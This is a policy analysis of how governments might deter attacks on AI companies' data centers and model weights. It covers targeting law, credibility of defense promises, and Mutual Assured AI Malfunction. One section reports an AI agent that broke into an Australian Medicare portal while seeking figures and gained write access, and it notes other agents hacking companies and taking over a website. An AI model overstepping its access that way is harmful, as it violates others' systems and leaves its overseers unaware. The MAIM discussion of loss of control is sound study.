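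Whether a data center is a military target can depend on what it is currently being used for. The Intercept (2026) gives the example of an $11 billion Amazon data center in Indiana whose 500,000 chips helped build Claude, which the American military reportedly used in the war. Having trained the model in the past would not make the site a target. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, says it could become one if it were currently training the model for military use, for instance to recognize objects better.

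Harding wants to protect these companies largely because the armed forces depend on them, but the same dependence can make their buildings lawful targets. The United States could still treat a strike on such a building as an attack, just as it would if Iran bombed an air base, but it could not assume that other countries would condemn the strike. Its case would be stronger if it kept military work in separate buildings. The law already calls for governments to do this where feasible, and the Pentagon has its own cloud regions.

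### Four choices in any declaration

A government that promised to treat attacks on AI companies as attacks on the nation would have to decide which companies to cover, which acts count as attacks, how to respond, and how much of this to leave vague.

Harding would cover "critical" American companies without naming them, so an adversary couldn't look up which companies are unprotected. A published list would also show adversaries the most valuable targets, and listed companies could advertise American military protection to their customers. However, it is not always clear what counts as an American company's asset. In the Gulf, American firms own some facilities, rent others and run some with local partners. Stargate UAE is the product of a partnership between two governments. An adversary might disagree in good faith with Washington about who owned the facility it had attacked.

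The government could avoid part of this problem by naming sites instead of companies. It could declare that it will protect a few large campuses abroad, whoever owns them. The list would reveal little, since an adversary can already find these campuses on a map, and it would be short enough for the military to plan for. But an adversary might see unlisted sites as safe targets, and these could include dozens of ordinary buildings where a frontier developer runs its model.

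Harding does not define an attack. The narrowest definition would keep the existing threshold for armed attack. A broader one would include wiping data or ruining a training run. Harding wants deterrence to protect data as well as life and health, which suggests the broader definition. The Gulf war gives that definition some support, because the permanent loss in Bahrain was data, and a hacker could have destroyed data without a drone.

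A broad definition of an attack would require the government to judge many more incidents, often with poor evidence of who was responsible. The government would also have to decide whether the definition covers attacks outside the building. A data center stops working if it loses enough cooling units, and it needs a power supply that may belong to another company or to the host country. A definition based on damage to the data center's operation would cover these cases, while one based on the company's property would miss some of them.

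Another problem is whether to count accidental hits as attacks. Counting them could let stray debris start a war, but excluding them would let an adversary call every hit an accident, as Iran might have done in Bahrain if Fars had kept quiet. A reasonable compromise would be to reserve force for deliberate attacks and demand compensation for accidents.

Harding wants the government to answer the first attack with force. She has a point that the first case sets expectations. Cheap weapons make the problem worse because an attacker can afford to keep trying. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* quotes the head of an energy company asking who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone can take out.

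The case against a fixed response is that nobody can choose what the first attack will look like. It might be a night-time fire at an empty warehouse, with uncertain evidence and no casualties. A president who had promised decisive force would then have to kill people over property or break the promise the first time it was tested. The danger would be much greater with a nuclear-armed adversary than with Iran. Sanctions or a cyber operation might suit such a case better. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rival states might also strike a data center to stop an AI project they feared, and a forceful reply could lead to a wider war.

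Harding would be vague about who is protected and firm about the response, whereas alliances usually do the opposite. NATO's members are publicly listed, but the treaty commits each of them only to such action as it "deems necessary" if another is attacked. Under Harding's policy, an adversary would know the penalty but have to guess who is protected, so it could more easily attack a protected target by mistake.

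Vagueness about which companies the promise covers would also leave their customers and insurers uncertain. One clear benefit is that the government could stay out of a minor incident without openly breaking its word. That would not settle whether an adversary would believe the promise in a major incident.

### The Qatar order and the satellite strategy

The United States has already made two promises that resemble parts of Harding's. President Trump made the first in an order signed on September 29, 2025, three weeks after Israel attacked Hamas leaders in Qatar. *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar* (Federal Register, 2025) commits the United States to regard any armed attack on Qatar's "territory, sovereignty, or critical infrastructure" as a threat to American peace and security. It promises "all lawful and appropriate measures", including military ones if necessary, and directs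 the Pentagon to plan for them jointly with Qatar.

The order does not define critical infrastructure, but this matters little for physical attacks, because a missile that hits any building in Qatar hits Qatari territory. The phrase matters more for a cyberattack on a power grid or a data center, if the attack did enough damage to count as armed. An American company's data center in Qatar therefore has some protection because of its location, but no comparable order covered the same company's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain.

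A daily news brief from the Council on Foreign Relations compares the wording of Trump's executive order on Qatar with NATO's mutual defense clause. Its legal basis is much weaker because the Senate did not ratify the order as it would a treaty. CSIS's *Why Trump's Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* calls the guarantee unprecedented for an Arab country but notes that the next president could easily reverse it. A declaration about AI companies would have the same weakness if a president issued it alone.

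Iran later named Qatar among the places where it was firing at American targets. Nukta's *Iran Guards say they targeted Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* includes an image from Iranian footage of one such launch in July 2026. The order did not keep Qatar out of the war, but this does not show that the order is useless, since Iran was already at war with the United States.

The second promise concerns private property more directly. In April 2024 the Pentagon published its *Commercial Space Integration Strategy*, which covers the privately owned satellites it uses for communications and images. The strategy relies mainly on international norms, shared warnings about threats and financial protection for the owners. It also says the government could use military force to defend commercial satellites "in appropriate circumstances".

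The Pentagon had reason to worry about attacks on commercial satellite services. As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat, whose customers included the Ukrainian military. The United States and its allies publicly blamed Russia that May but announced no military response. Later that year a Russian diplomat warned that commercial satellites helping Ukraine could become legitimate targets.

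The legal case is stronger for satellites than for data centers abroad. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a country keeps jurisdiction over the satellites it registers, much as it does over ships that fly its flag. Washington also wouldn't need a host government's consent. But destroying a satellite usually kills nobody, so a military response could easily look excessive.

| Choice | Harding's proposal | Qatar order | Satellite strategy |
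|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Critical American companies, unnamed | One country and its critical infrastructure | Commercial satellites that serve the Pentagon |
| Which acts count | An "attack", undefined | An armed attack | No fixed list |
| What response follows | Decisive force in the first case | Diplomatic, economic or military measures | Warnings and financial protection, with force as a possibility |
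| What stays vague | Which companies have protection | How strong the response will be | Whether the government will use force at all |

The satellite strategy is the better model for most AI infrastructure. It promises help the government can deliver, and it keeps force available without requiring it. That makes it a modest deterrent, because an adversary could conclude from the Viasat case that attacking a private network brings only a public accusation. A promise like the one to Qatar, which names a place and a range of responses, would be clearer for the few sites whose loss would seriously harm the country.

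### Backup insurance and early warning

A company that loses a data center in a war has few ways to recover the cost. Ordinary property insurance often excludes acts of war, and the attacker is unlikely to pay. Abuwasel cites a British company whose telegraph cables the US Navy cut during the Spanish-American War of 1898. An arbitration tribunal denied the company compensation in 1923 because the cables had served the enemy. Customers may also have claims against the company that lost the data center. Abuwasel expects courts in Dubai to treat war damage as a foreseeable risk that the cloud provider must bear.

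Governments have insured private property against war before. During the Second World War, the US government's War Damage Corporation insured homes and factories against enemy attack. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, private insurers withdrew much of the airlines' war coverage, and the federal government provided it instead. A 2002 law also commits the government to share insurers' losses from major terrorist attacks, but it mainly covers losses inside the United States and would not cover a drone strike in Dubai.

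Insurance can contribute to deterrence by denial, though it does not punish anyone. If Iran wanted to frighten American companies out of the Gulf, an insured company that rebuilt there would partly defeat that aim. Insurance would do less to deter an enemy who wanted to interrupt military computing for a week or destroy data that had no backup.

Whether this was sensible would depend on the price. Suppose a $20 billion data center has a 2 percent chance of being destroyed each year. The expected loss is $400 million a year, so a government that charged an annual premium of $100 million would be subsidizing the owner by $300 million a year to build in a dangerous place. A premium close to the real risk would push companies toward safer sites. The government could also require companies to keep copies of customers' data in another country, although some host countries forbid this for sensitive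 data.

Better intelligence sharing would cost far less. A few days' warning would let a company move its customers' work and copy data out of the region, though it could not stop a drone. Amazon told customers to do this after the first strikes, and those who did were much less exposed when the losses became permanent. For an AI developer, a warning would be most useful during a long training run, because the company could save the unfinished model at a distant site and resume there if it had enough chips.

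### The five elements under Harding's policy

| Element | Declaration | Intelligence sharing and backup insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Owner defense | Kept | Kept, but the state bears some of the loss if defense fails |
| Voluntary state help | Kept | Kept and expanded |
| State monopoly on retaliation | Kept | Kept |
| Response threshold set by effects | Changed: the victim's importance counts as well as the damage | Kept |
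| Tolerance of espionage | Kept, unless the government defines "attack" to include theft | Kept |

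## Whether a promise to defend a private firm would be believed, and its price

A promise to treat an attack on an AI company as an attack on the nation will deter a foreign government only if that government believes it. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, explains why such promises are hard to believe. Schelling wrote that nobody seemed to doubt that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France.

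### Making a threat on someone else's behalf

Schelling distinguished roughly between threats to defend the homeland, which are believable even if nobody states them, and threats to fight for someone else, which are a matter of policy. A government can sincerely threaten to fight for someone else and still change its mind when the time comes to act.

A US promise to defend an AI company's data center in Virginia is like a promise to defend California, while a promise to defend its building in Dubai is like a promise to defend France, which is harder to make believable. The theft of the company's model weights fits neither comparison well, because no country has gone to war over anything like it.

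A smaller threatened penalty is also easier to believe. Defense Priorities (2025), a Washington think tank that favors a restrained foreign policy, argues that extended deterrence is less credible when the fate of the protected party is not vital to the protector. Its argument concerns nuclear threats, where the protector risks annihilation. Sanctions over a stolen model would harm the United States far less, so a thief has more reason to expect them than an air strike.

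During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy used nearly the same formula as Emily Harding's proposal. He said that the United States would regard any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States, and would retaliate in full. Schelling points out that the threat clashed with Kennedy's policy of matching the response to the provocation. Schelling still found it "not entirely incredible", and thought that merely announcing it must have made full-scale war somewhat more likely if a missile had exploded.

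A promise to defend an AI company would be harder to believe. Everyone would have noticed a nuclear explosion, and Kennedy had said in advance whom he would blame for one. A secret theft of model weights might take months to discover and trace. By then the president would be deciding calmly, with time to find reasons not to retaliate.

Schelling's remedy is for a government to remove its own ways out of a promise. A commander who burns the bridge behind his troops convinces the enemy that they will fight, because they can no longer retreat. Schelling thought that when deterrence failed, it was usually because someone had spotted a way out that the American government had left itself. Harding's refusal to name the protected companies leaves the government a large way out, since it could say that the victim was not on its undisclosed list.

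A first attack might be minor or unclear, so a promise that leaves the state no way out makes sense only for a few grave and obvious acts, such as the destruction of a named campus.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

A government can make a promise more believable by ensuring that it would suffer for breaking it, or by spending money in advance. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) called the first method tying hands and the second sinking costs. Leaders usually tie their hands by making threats that their own public would punish them for failing to carry out. They can sink costs by mobilizing troops, for instance.

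The US government could tie its hands over AI by passing a law that imposes fixed sanctions on any state the president finds has stolen a frontier model's weights. The law could let the president waive the sanctions, but only with a public explanation to Congress. The government could sink costs by spending several hundred million dollars on air defenses around a data center. It couldn't recover that money whether or not an attack came, and a government that cared little about the site would be unlikely to spend it.

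In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, which means making public commitments that would hurt them politically to break, although this also makes war more likely. The method depends on voters noticing and caring when a leader backs down. They would notice if a president ignored the bombing of an American data center, but they might never hear about a secret theft, and some would not mind if the government failed to retaliate for an attack on a very rich company. Public commitments are therefore better suited to deterring physical attacks than espionage.

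Many real measures sink costs and tie hands at once, and the political scientist Slantchev argues that military moves do so. Stationing soldiers at a data center, for example, would cost the government money in advance and make an attack that killed some of them very hard to ignore. American troops in Berlin served the same purpose.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more types of signal. Installment costs are payments that a government commits to making over time, such as the upkeep of a garrison. Reducible costs are paid in advance, but the government can recover some of the value later, depending on what it does. Spare transformers and chips for a protected campus might be an example, because they would be largely wasted unless the government meant to keep the site running under attack. In Quek's experiments, all four types improved credibility when the costs were high,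 but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. That is encouraging for AI, since spare equipment is useful even if it doesn't make the promise more credible.

### How better defense lowers the punishment needed

Suppose a foreign government is considering whether to sabotage a developer's training run. Success would be worth $500 million to it, and the attempt would cost $20 million. It thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the United States would retaliate after a successful attack.

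If the company's defenses stop half of such attempts, the attacker's average gain before any retaliation is $230 million (half of $500 million, minus the $20 million). Retaliation would follow only one attempt in ten, because the attack must succeed and the United States must then decide to respond. The retaliation would therefore have to cost the attacker $2.3 billion to cancel the gain.

In the notation of the earlier formula for theft, the punishment needed is

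L = (B − K/(1 − q)) / p

where B is the value of success, K the cost of the attempt, q the share of attempts that the defenses stop, and p the chance of retaliation.

| Attempts the defenses stop | Punishment needed if the chance of retaliation is 20% | Punishment needed if it is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.3 billion | $1.15 billion |
| 90% | $1.5 billion | $750 million |
| 95% | $500 million | $250 million |
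| 96% | None | None |

Better defense makes the most difference when most attempts are already being stopped. Raising the share stopped from 50 to 90 percent reduces the punishment needed to deter attempts by about a third, and raising it from 90 to 95 percent cuts the punishment needed by another two-thirds.

Better defense may also make the threat more believable, because the threat can be smaller. The United States might need sweeping sanctions to cost a foreign government $2.3 billion, and the attacker might doubt that it would impose them because they would hurt American companies too. It could impose a $500 million loss by sanctioning a few firms. If the attacker finds the smaller threat easier to believe, the relevant figure moves from the middle column towards the right-hand one.

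The United States could also lower the required punishment by retaliating for failed attempts. With defenses that stop half of attacks and a 20 percent chance of retaliation after any attempt, a punishment of $1.15 billion would be enough. However, retaliation for a failed attempt is harder to justify to the public because the attempt did little or no damage.

### Whether a protected company would spend less on security

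Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else would bear the losses. A cyclist whose bicycle is fully insured may not bother with a good lock.

A company protected by a threat of retaliation is less tempted to neglect security than an insured company, because retaliation doesn't compensate it for its losses. If a foreign agency steals the company's model, the company still loses its lead, whatever the government does to the agency. But if the threat deters attacks, the company can expect fewer of them, so security is worth less to it.

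For example, suppose a company has a 40 percent chance each year of facing a serious attempt at theft, and would lose $1 billion if the attempt succeeded. A security program costing $100 million a year would cut the chance that an attempt succeeds from 50 percent to 20 percent. The program would prevent an average of $120 million in losses a year, which is more than it costs. If a government guarantee cut the chance of an attempt to 10 percent, the program would prevent only $30 million in losses a year, and the company would drop it.

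The company would still be safer than before, because the yearly chance of a theft would fall from 8 percent with the program alone to 5 percent with the guarantee alone. With both it would be 2 percent, so by dropping the program the company would give up half of the possible improvement. Dropping it could also undermine the guarantee, because a foreign agency that saw the weaker defenses might decide that the theft was worth the risk of punishment.

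A company could also build in riskier places. Schelling describes how Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader on Taiwan, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island close to the Chinese mainland. Evacuating them under fire would have been very difficult, so the United States probably had no choice but to help if China attacked. An AI company might similarly build its largest campus in a dangerous region because land and power are cheap there, and expect the US military to protect it.

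The usual answer is to protect only companies that meet a security standard, but the threat to leave the others unprotected is also hard to believe. If a company failed its inspection and a foreign state then stole a model that could help develop biological weapons, the theft would endanger the country just as much as if the company had passed. The company knows the government would still want to respond. Banks that are too big to fail have a similar advantage over governments that threaten not to rescue them. Publicly withdrawing protection from a company would also show foreign agencies that it is a vulnerable target.

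A better arrangement would be to keep the threat against foreign attackers unconditional and penalize the company separately. The government could fine a developer that failed an inspection, cancel its backup insurance or bar it from federal contracts. Officials would find it easier to impose these penalties than to stand aside during an attack, so the company would have more reason to take them seriously.

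### Defending a company the government is fighting

The US government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 raises the question of whether it would defend a company it was fighting in court. The Pentagon decided to exclude Anthropic's Claude models from its supply chain after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance.

The Pentagon acted under a 2018 law on federal purchasing. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may, among other things, sabotage a product or otherwise manipulate it to disrupt its use. Before excluding a supplier, the agency head must find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

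In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on September 25, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. The majority rejected Anthropic's free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not the company's support for AI regulation.

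In August, a federal court in California had reached the opposite conclusion about a parallel designation under another law, finding it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to a November summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive.

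Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for basing key parts of its ruling on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood when Morse wrote on November 20.

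The government's other dispute with Anthropic affected all of the company's customers. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes his letter, which covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not screen its users by nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide. Lawfare reported in October that the models returned on July 1.

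According to Ferren's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, the order followed reports that unauthorized people had gained access to restricted models and that users could sometimes get around the safeguards in public ones. Ferren, a former Pentagon cyber strategist, argues that such abrupt orders make allies doubt whether they can rely on American AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly used the episode to warn other leaders of the danger. Allies' doubt also matters for deterrence, because sanctions on a foreign thief work better when allies join them.

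A foreign intelligence agency would have trouble working out how much Washington values Anthropic. President Trump said in June that the company was no longer a national security threat, but his administration kept defending the Pentagon's exclusion of the company in court. Meanwhile, the NSA was using one of the company's models. An agency might conclude that the best time to attack a company is while it is quarreling with its own government. The quarrel also makes it harder for the president to bind himself to a promise of defense, since fewer voters would blame him for failing to defend a company that his own officials had called a risk.

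The government can want to keep a company's models out of China's hands even if it dislikes the company. The Pentagon objected to depending on Claude for its own work, but a foreign power with a stolen copy could remove the restrictions that caused the dispute. The loss to the United States would be just as large if the company were out of favor. A clear promise would therefore cover a kind of asset, such as the weights of any model above a certain level of capability, whoever owned it. Congress could put this promise in a statute so that an angry official could not withdraw the protection by letter.

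The opposite danger is that the government will use its protection as leverage over the company. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the D.C. Circuit's ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the industry association CCIA, warns that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk. A company that also relied on the government to deter foreign attacks would find such demands even harder to refuse.

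### Answering for what a company's systems do abroad

If a state protects a company, other states may blame it for what the company does. In June 2026 an AI agent from the American company OpenAI broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme of Australia, a US ally. OpenAI had asked the agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to find figures on Australia's spending on medicines, and it tried several methods to get them. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent reached both public and non-public files. Investigators found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

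The agent entered on June 18 and could then write files to the server. OpenAI discovered the breach on August 11, 54 days later, and took another 30 days to tell the Australian government, according to *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026). OpenAI sent the news to a general government mailbox, and Australia's cyber security agency did not hear of it until September 15.

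Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident unacceptable and ordered an urgent review, including advice on whether to involve the police. *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says* (Combs, 2026) covered his warning to the company. On September 28, OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have responded better.

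Australia treated the breach mainly as the company's fault. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* notes that nobody suggested Washington had ordered it. Its author, Cory Alpert, a former Biden White House official, thinks Australia would have assumed the attack was deliberate if the agent had belonged to a Russian or Chinese organization. China might make the same assumption about an American agent in a Chinese government network.

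International law would mostly support Australia's approach. Under articles the UN International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is generally not responsible for what private companies do. It is responsible in a few situations, such as when a company acts on its instructions or under its direction or control, or when the state acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own. None of these seems to describe the Medicare breach.

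A promise to defend OpenAI from foreign attack would not by itself make the United States responsible for the company's breach, because defending a company is different from endorsing everything it does. But endorsing the act afterwards can make a state responsible. The International Court of Justice did not attribute the militants' 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran to the Iranian state, but it held Iran directly responsible for the continuing occupation once the country's leaders had approved it and decided to prolong it. To avoid becoming responsible in this way, Washington should avoid justifying a breach, even while it protects the company from attack.

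A state can break the law by failing to stop harm done by private parties. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships from mines in its waters, although nobody had proved that Albania laid them. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. It said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Governments disagree about whether this duty is binding for cyber operations.

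It would be hard to argue that the United States knew about the Medicare breach in June, when even OpenAI didn't. Later incidents would be harder to excuse. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (2026), by the international lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem, lists several other incidents from 2026, including the takeover of a German website by OpenAI agents and the hacking of three companies by an Anthropic model. With closer security partnerships, the government would also know more about what developers are doing. And after the June export control order, it could hardly claim it was unable to stop a company from running a dangerous model.

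Van Benthem also asks whether a state can violate another's sovereignty without meaning to. Under one widely used test, a violation requires either infringing the other state's territory or interfering with its government's functions. Copying files from a statistics portal is at most a doubtful case, but an agent that shut down a country's benefit payments would much more clearly affect government functions.

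Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues that AI companies should be liable for their systems' conduct and that current American law does not do enough to make them so. Such liability would help the United States promise to defend a developer from foreign sabotage while still leaving the developer to compensate foreign victims of its own agents. A foreign government that could get compensation in court would have less reason to blame Washington.

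The Medicare case is also a reason for caution before retaliating. If a Chinese company's agent broke into an American developer while looking for data, the intrusion might look like state espionage, and Beijing might not know about it. Australia had weeks to investigate, but leaders in a crisis might have only minutes. A government that has promised to respond to every attack on a developer should therefore require evidence that a state directed the intrusion, unless it needs to act at once to stop serious damage.

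### Which conditions a company could accept

A government could reduce all of these problems by attaching conditions to its protection. Some conditions would be a small burden for a multinational company, while others would threaten its business.

| Condition | Purpose | Could a multinational company accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Meet a security standard, checked by mock attacks | Limits moral hazard | Probably, if its American rivals must meet the same standard |
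| Keep detailed network records and report intrusions within days | Helps identify attackers | Yes, if the government keeps the reports confidential |
| Get approval before protection covers a new site abroad | Prevents another Quemoy | Yes for a few large campuses, but not for every rented server |
| Quickly report and pay for harm that its own systems cause abroad | Reduces the risk that other states will blame Washington | Probably, up to an amount it can insure |
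| Keep foreign nationals away from its best models | Reduces espionage | Only for the few jobs with access to weights |
| Give the military unrestricted use of its models | Ends disputes over control | Some companies might, but Anthropic has refused |
| Give the government a share of the company | Makes the company's loss partly the nation's | Only at a good price, and at some cost to foreign sales |

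The reporting condition should cover the company's own mistakes as well as attacks on it. OpenAI told Australia about the breach 84 days after it happened, and a government that had promised to protect the company would want to know about such an incident before the foreign victim complained. Reporting deadlines would help only once the company had noticed the problem, so the condition should also require the company to monitor what its agents do.

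Foreign sites are subject to local law. An American inspector can't enter a data center in Frankfurt without permission, and German law may forbid the company from sending customers' data to Washington. The company could more easily accept conditions on the security of its model weights, which it controls everywhere, than on access to the customer data stored beside them. It might also limit the arrangement to sites that hold its most capable models.

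Foreign customers will want to know that the protector can't cut them off. RUSI recalls that Microsoft promised its European customers it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. A developer could hardly make a similar promise if it had accepted a condition letting Washington switch off its models at will. It could accept a narrower power, limited to a defined emergency, with a time limit and a right of appeal.

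Shareholders would probably object less to security spending that rivals must match than to conditions that could suddenly stop sales. The June order took Anthropic's two newest models off the market for almost three weeks, several months before the company's shares began trading. Listed companies must also tell investors about important risks, so an agreement that let the government close down a main product would be hard to keep secret lawfully. The general terms would have to be public, even if the details of the defenses were not.

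A government stake in an AI company might make a promise to respond to an attack more believable, because the attack would destroy some public property. RUSI notes that President Trump and other officials have favored taking such stakes, as the government did when it took 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. State ownership does not automatically make a company's conduct the state's own under international law, but foreign governments might still suspect that one of the company's agents in their networks was working for the U.S. government.

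The government has less bargaining power than a list of conditions suggests. Even if a company rejected them all, the armed forces would still defend its main buildings, which are in the United States, from missiles. The company would also expect some response to the theft of a dangerous model, because the thief could harm others. The government can realistically withhold only optional help, such as classified warnings, backup insurance and protection for sites abroad. Imposing the conditions that a company would find most burdensome would probably require a law that binds it whether or not it wants protection.

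## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and its premises

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on states being ready to attack foreign AI companies, whereas security partnerships and threats of retaliation aim to prevent such attacks. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data.

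Hendrycks and colleagues write about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might dominate all the others, or it might lose control of the AI, which could be as bad for everyone. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any state's attempt to build superintelligence before it succeeds. If every government expects sabotage, none has much reason to try.

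Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is meant above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. This goes further than using AI to assist human researchers, because thousands of copies of an AI system could work at machine speed.

Under MAIM, a foreign state would threaten to wreck an American developer's computers to deter the United States from racing ahead, and the United States would make the same threat in return. Emily Harding's policy, by contrast, would have the United States deter foreign states from such attacks.

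Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will tend to behave this way whether or not anyone recommends it, and that governments should make the standoff safer. They say they are not advocating attacks.

### The escalation ladder

The threat has several levels, which a state could climb one at a time.

| Step | What the state does | How it deters |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out what a rival is building and how close it is | Makes the later steps possible |
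| Covert sabotage | Secretly slows or spoils the project | Denial |
| Overt cyberattack | Visibly disrupts the project | Denial |
| Physical attack | Destroys data centers or the infrastructure they need | Mainly denial |
| Broader hostilities | Threatens or attacks things unrelated to AI | Punishment |

Hendrycks and colleagues call attacks on a rival's AI project "maiming attacks" and treat physical attacks as a last resort. Starting with milder measures gives the rival a chance to stop and lets the attacker find out whether those measures are enough. Each further step shows that the attacker is serious.

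### Upkeep

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat would arise on its own, but that governments would have to maintain it to prevent an accidental war. They want governments to tell each other which AI projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond. A government that knows the threshold can stay below it, and is less likely to mistake a limited attack for the start of a general war.

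States would also build large data centers in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections would help a government distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that only runs chatbots for consumers. AI systems might eventually carry out some of these inspections, and they could reveal less of the owner's confidential work than human inspectors would.

Finally, states would agree not to fortify their AI projects heavily. A government that buried its data centers under a mountain might only want to protect them, but its rivals could conclude that it was preparing to seek dominance and attack before it finished. This agreement conflicts with the effort to give developers the strongest possible security.

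### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without the other destroying it in return. MAD depends on retaliation, so each side needs weapons that would survive a surprise attack but has to use them only if the other attacks. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival has attacked anyone.

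Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) inverts the logic that kept the nuclear peace. In his view, mutual assured destruction was stable because a first strike was futile, whereas MAIM makes first strikes routine policy.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney name seven features of nuclear deterrence that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction lacks or may lack. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and the victim's own weapons will probably survive and reach their targets. Nuclear weapons also don't launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. AI has no equivalent of a launch, a project may be hard to detect, and sabotage may fail or leave no evidence of who did it.

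In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at Hendrycks's center, reply that the comparison was only a teaching aid. They instead compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program. They argue that MAIM doesn't require retaliation or attribution, because a project that malfunctions has failed no matter who caused the malfunction.

The reply works for a single act of sabotage but less well for the escalation ladder. A government that doesn't know who damaged its project can't tell whose demands it has to meet. It might also blame the wrong country. If Russia secretly sabotaged an American project and Washington blamed China, the United States and China could end up in a conflict that neither wanted.

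MAIM deters mainly by what Glenn Snyder called denial, because the rival expects its project to fail. But in Snyder's account, soldiers achieved denial by blocking an invader on allied territory. MAIM requires one state to damage property in another, which the victim will probably regard as an attack. Punishment is held in reserve as the last step of escalation.

The case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on five premises: a lead in AI could be decisive, rivals would detect a project approaching such a lead, they could disable the project, they would be willing to do so, and the threatened state would hold back.

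### A lead in AI could be decisive

Hendrycks and Khoja worry less about any particular weapon than about a state that could invent and field new weapons faster than anyone could respond. Such a state might even find a way to neutralize its rivals' nuclear forces.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any country would get far enough ahead. In April 2025 they thought China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal an American model. A reply below their article calls such theft "arguably a type of maiming attack", because it narrows the gap between the two countries. On that view, stealing a model could be an alternative to sabotaging one.

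Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a short lead into a large one. If automation made research ten times faster, for instance, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. The rival could start its own recursion six months later, so the leader would have to use its advantage quickly.

Mazarr thinks this would be difficult. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and much earlier in some fields than in others. Even a brilliant weapon design has to be tested and manufactured, which could take years.

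Nuclear weapons are a harder problem for the premise. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025), Oscar Delaney, a researcher at IAPS and one of the two critics above, argues that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every weapon in a large arsenal, and that dozens of surviving warheads might be enough for devastating retaliation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite James Fearon's similar argument that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures available to nuclear states. Rendall et al. are less sure, and compare humans speculating about this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

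MAIM could operate even if the premise is false, because governments act on what they believe. Rendall and colleagues warn that unjustified fears of a disarming attack could still make states quick to strike in a crisis. Those states would then be risking war to prevent an attack that was never going to happen.

### Rivals would see it coming

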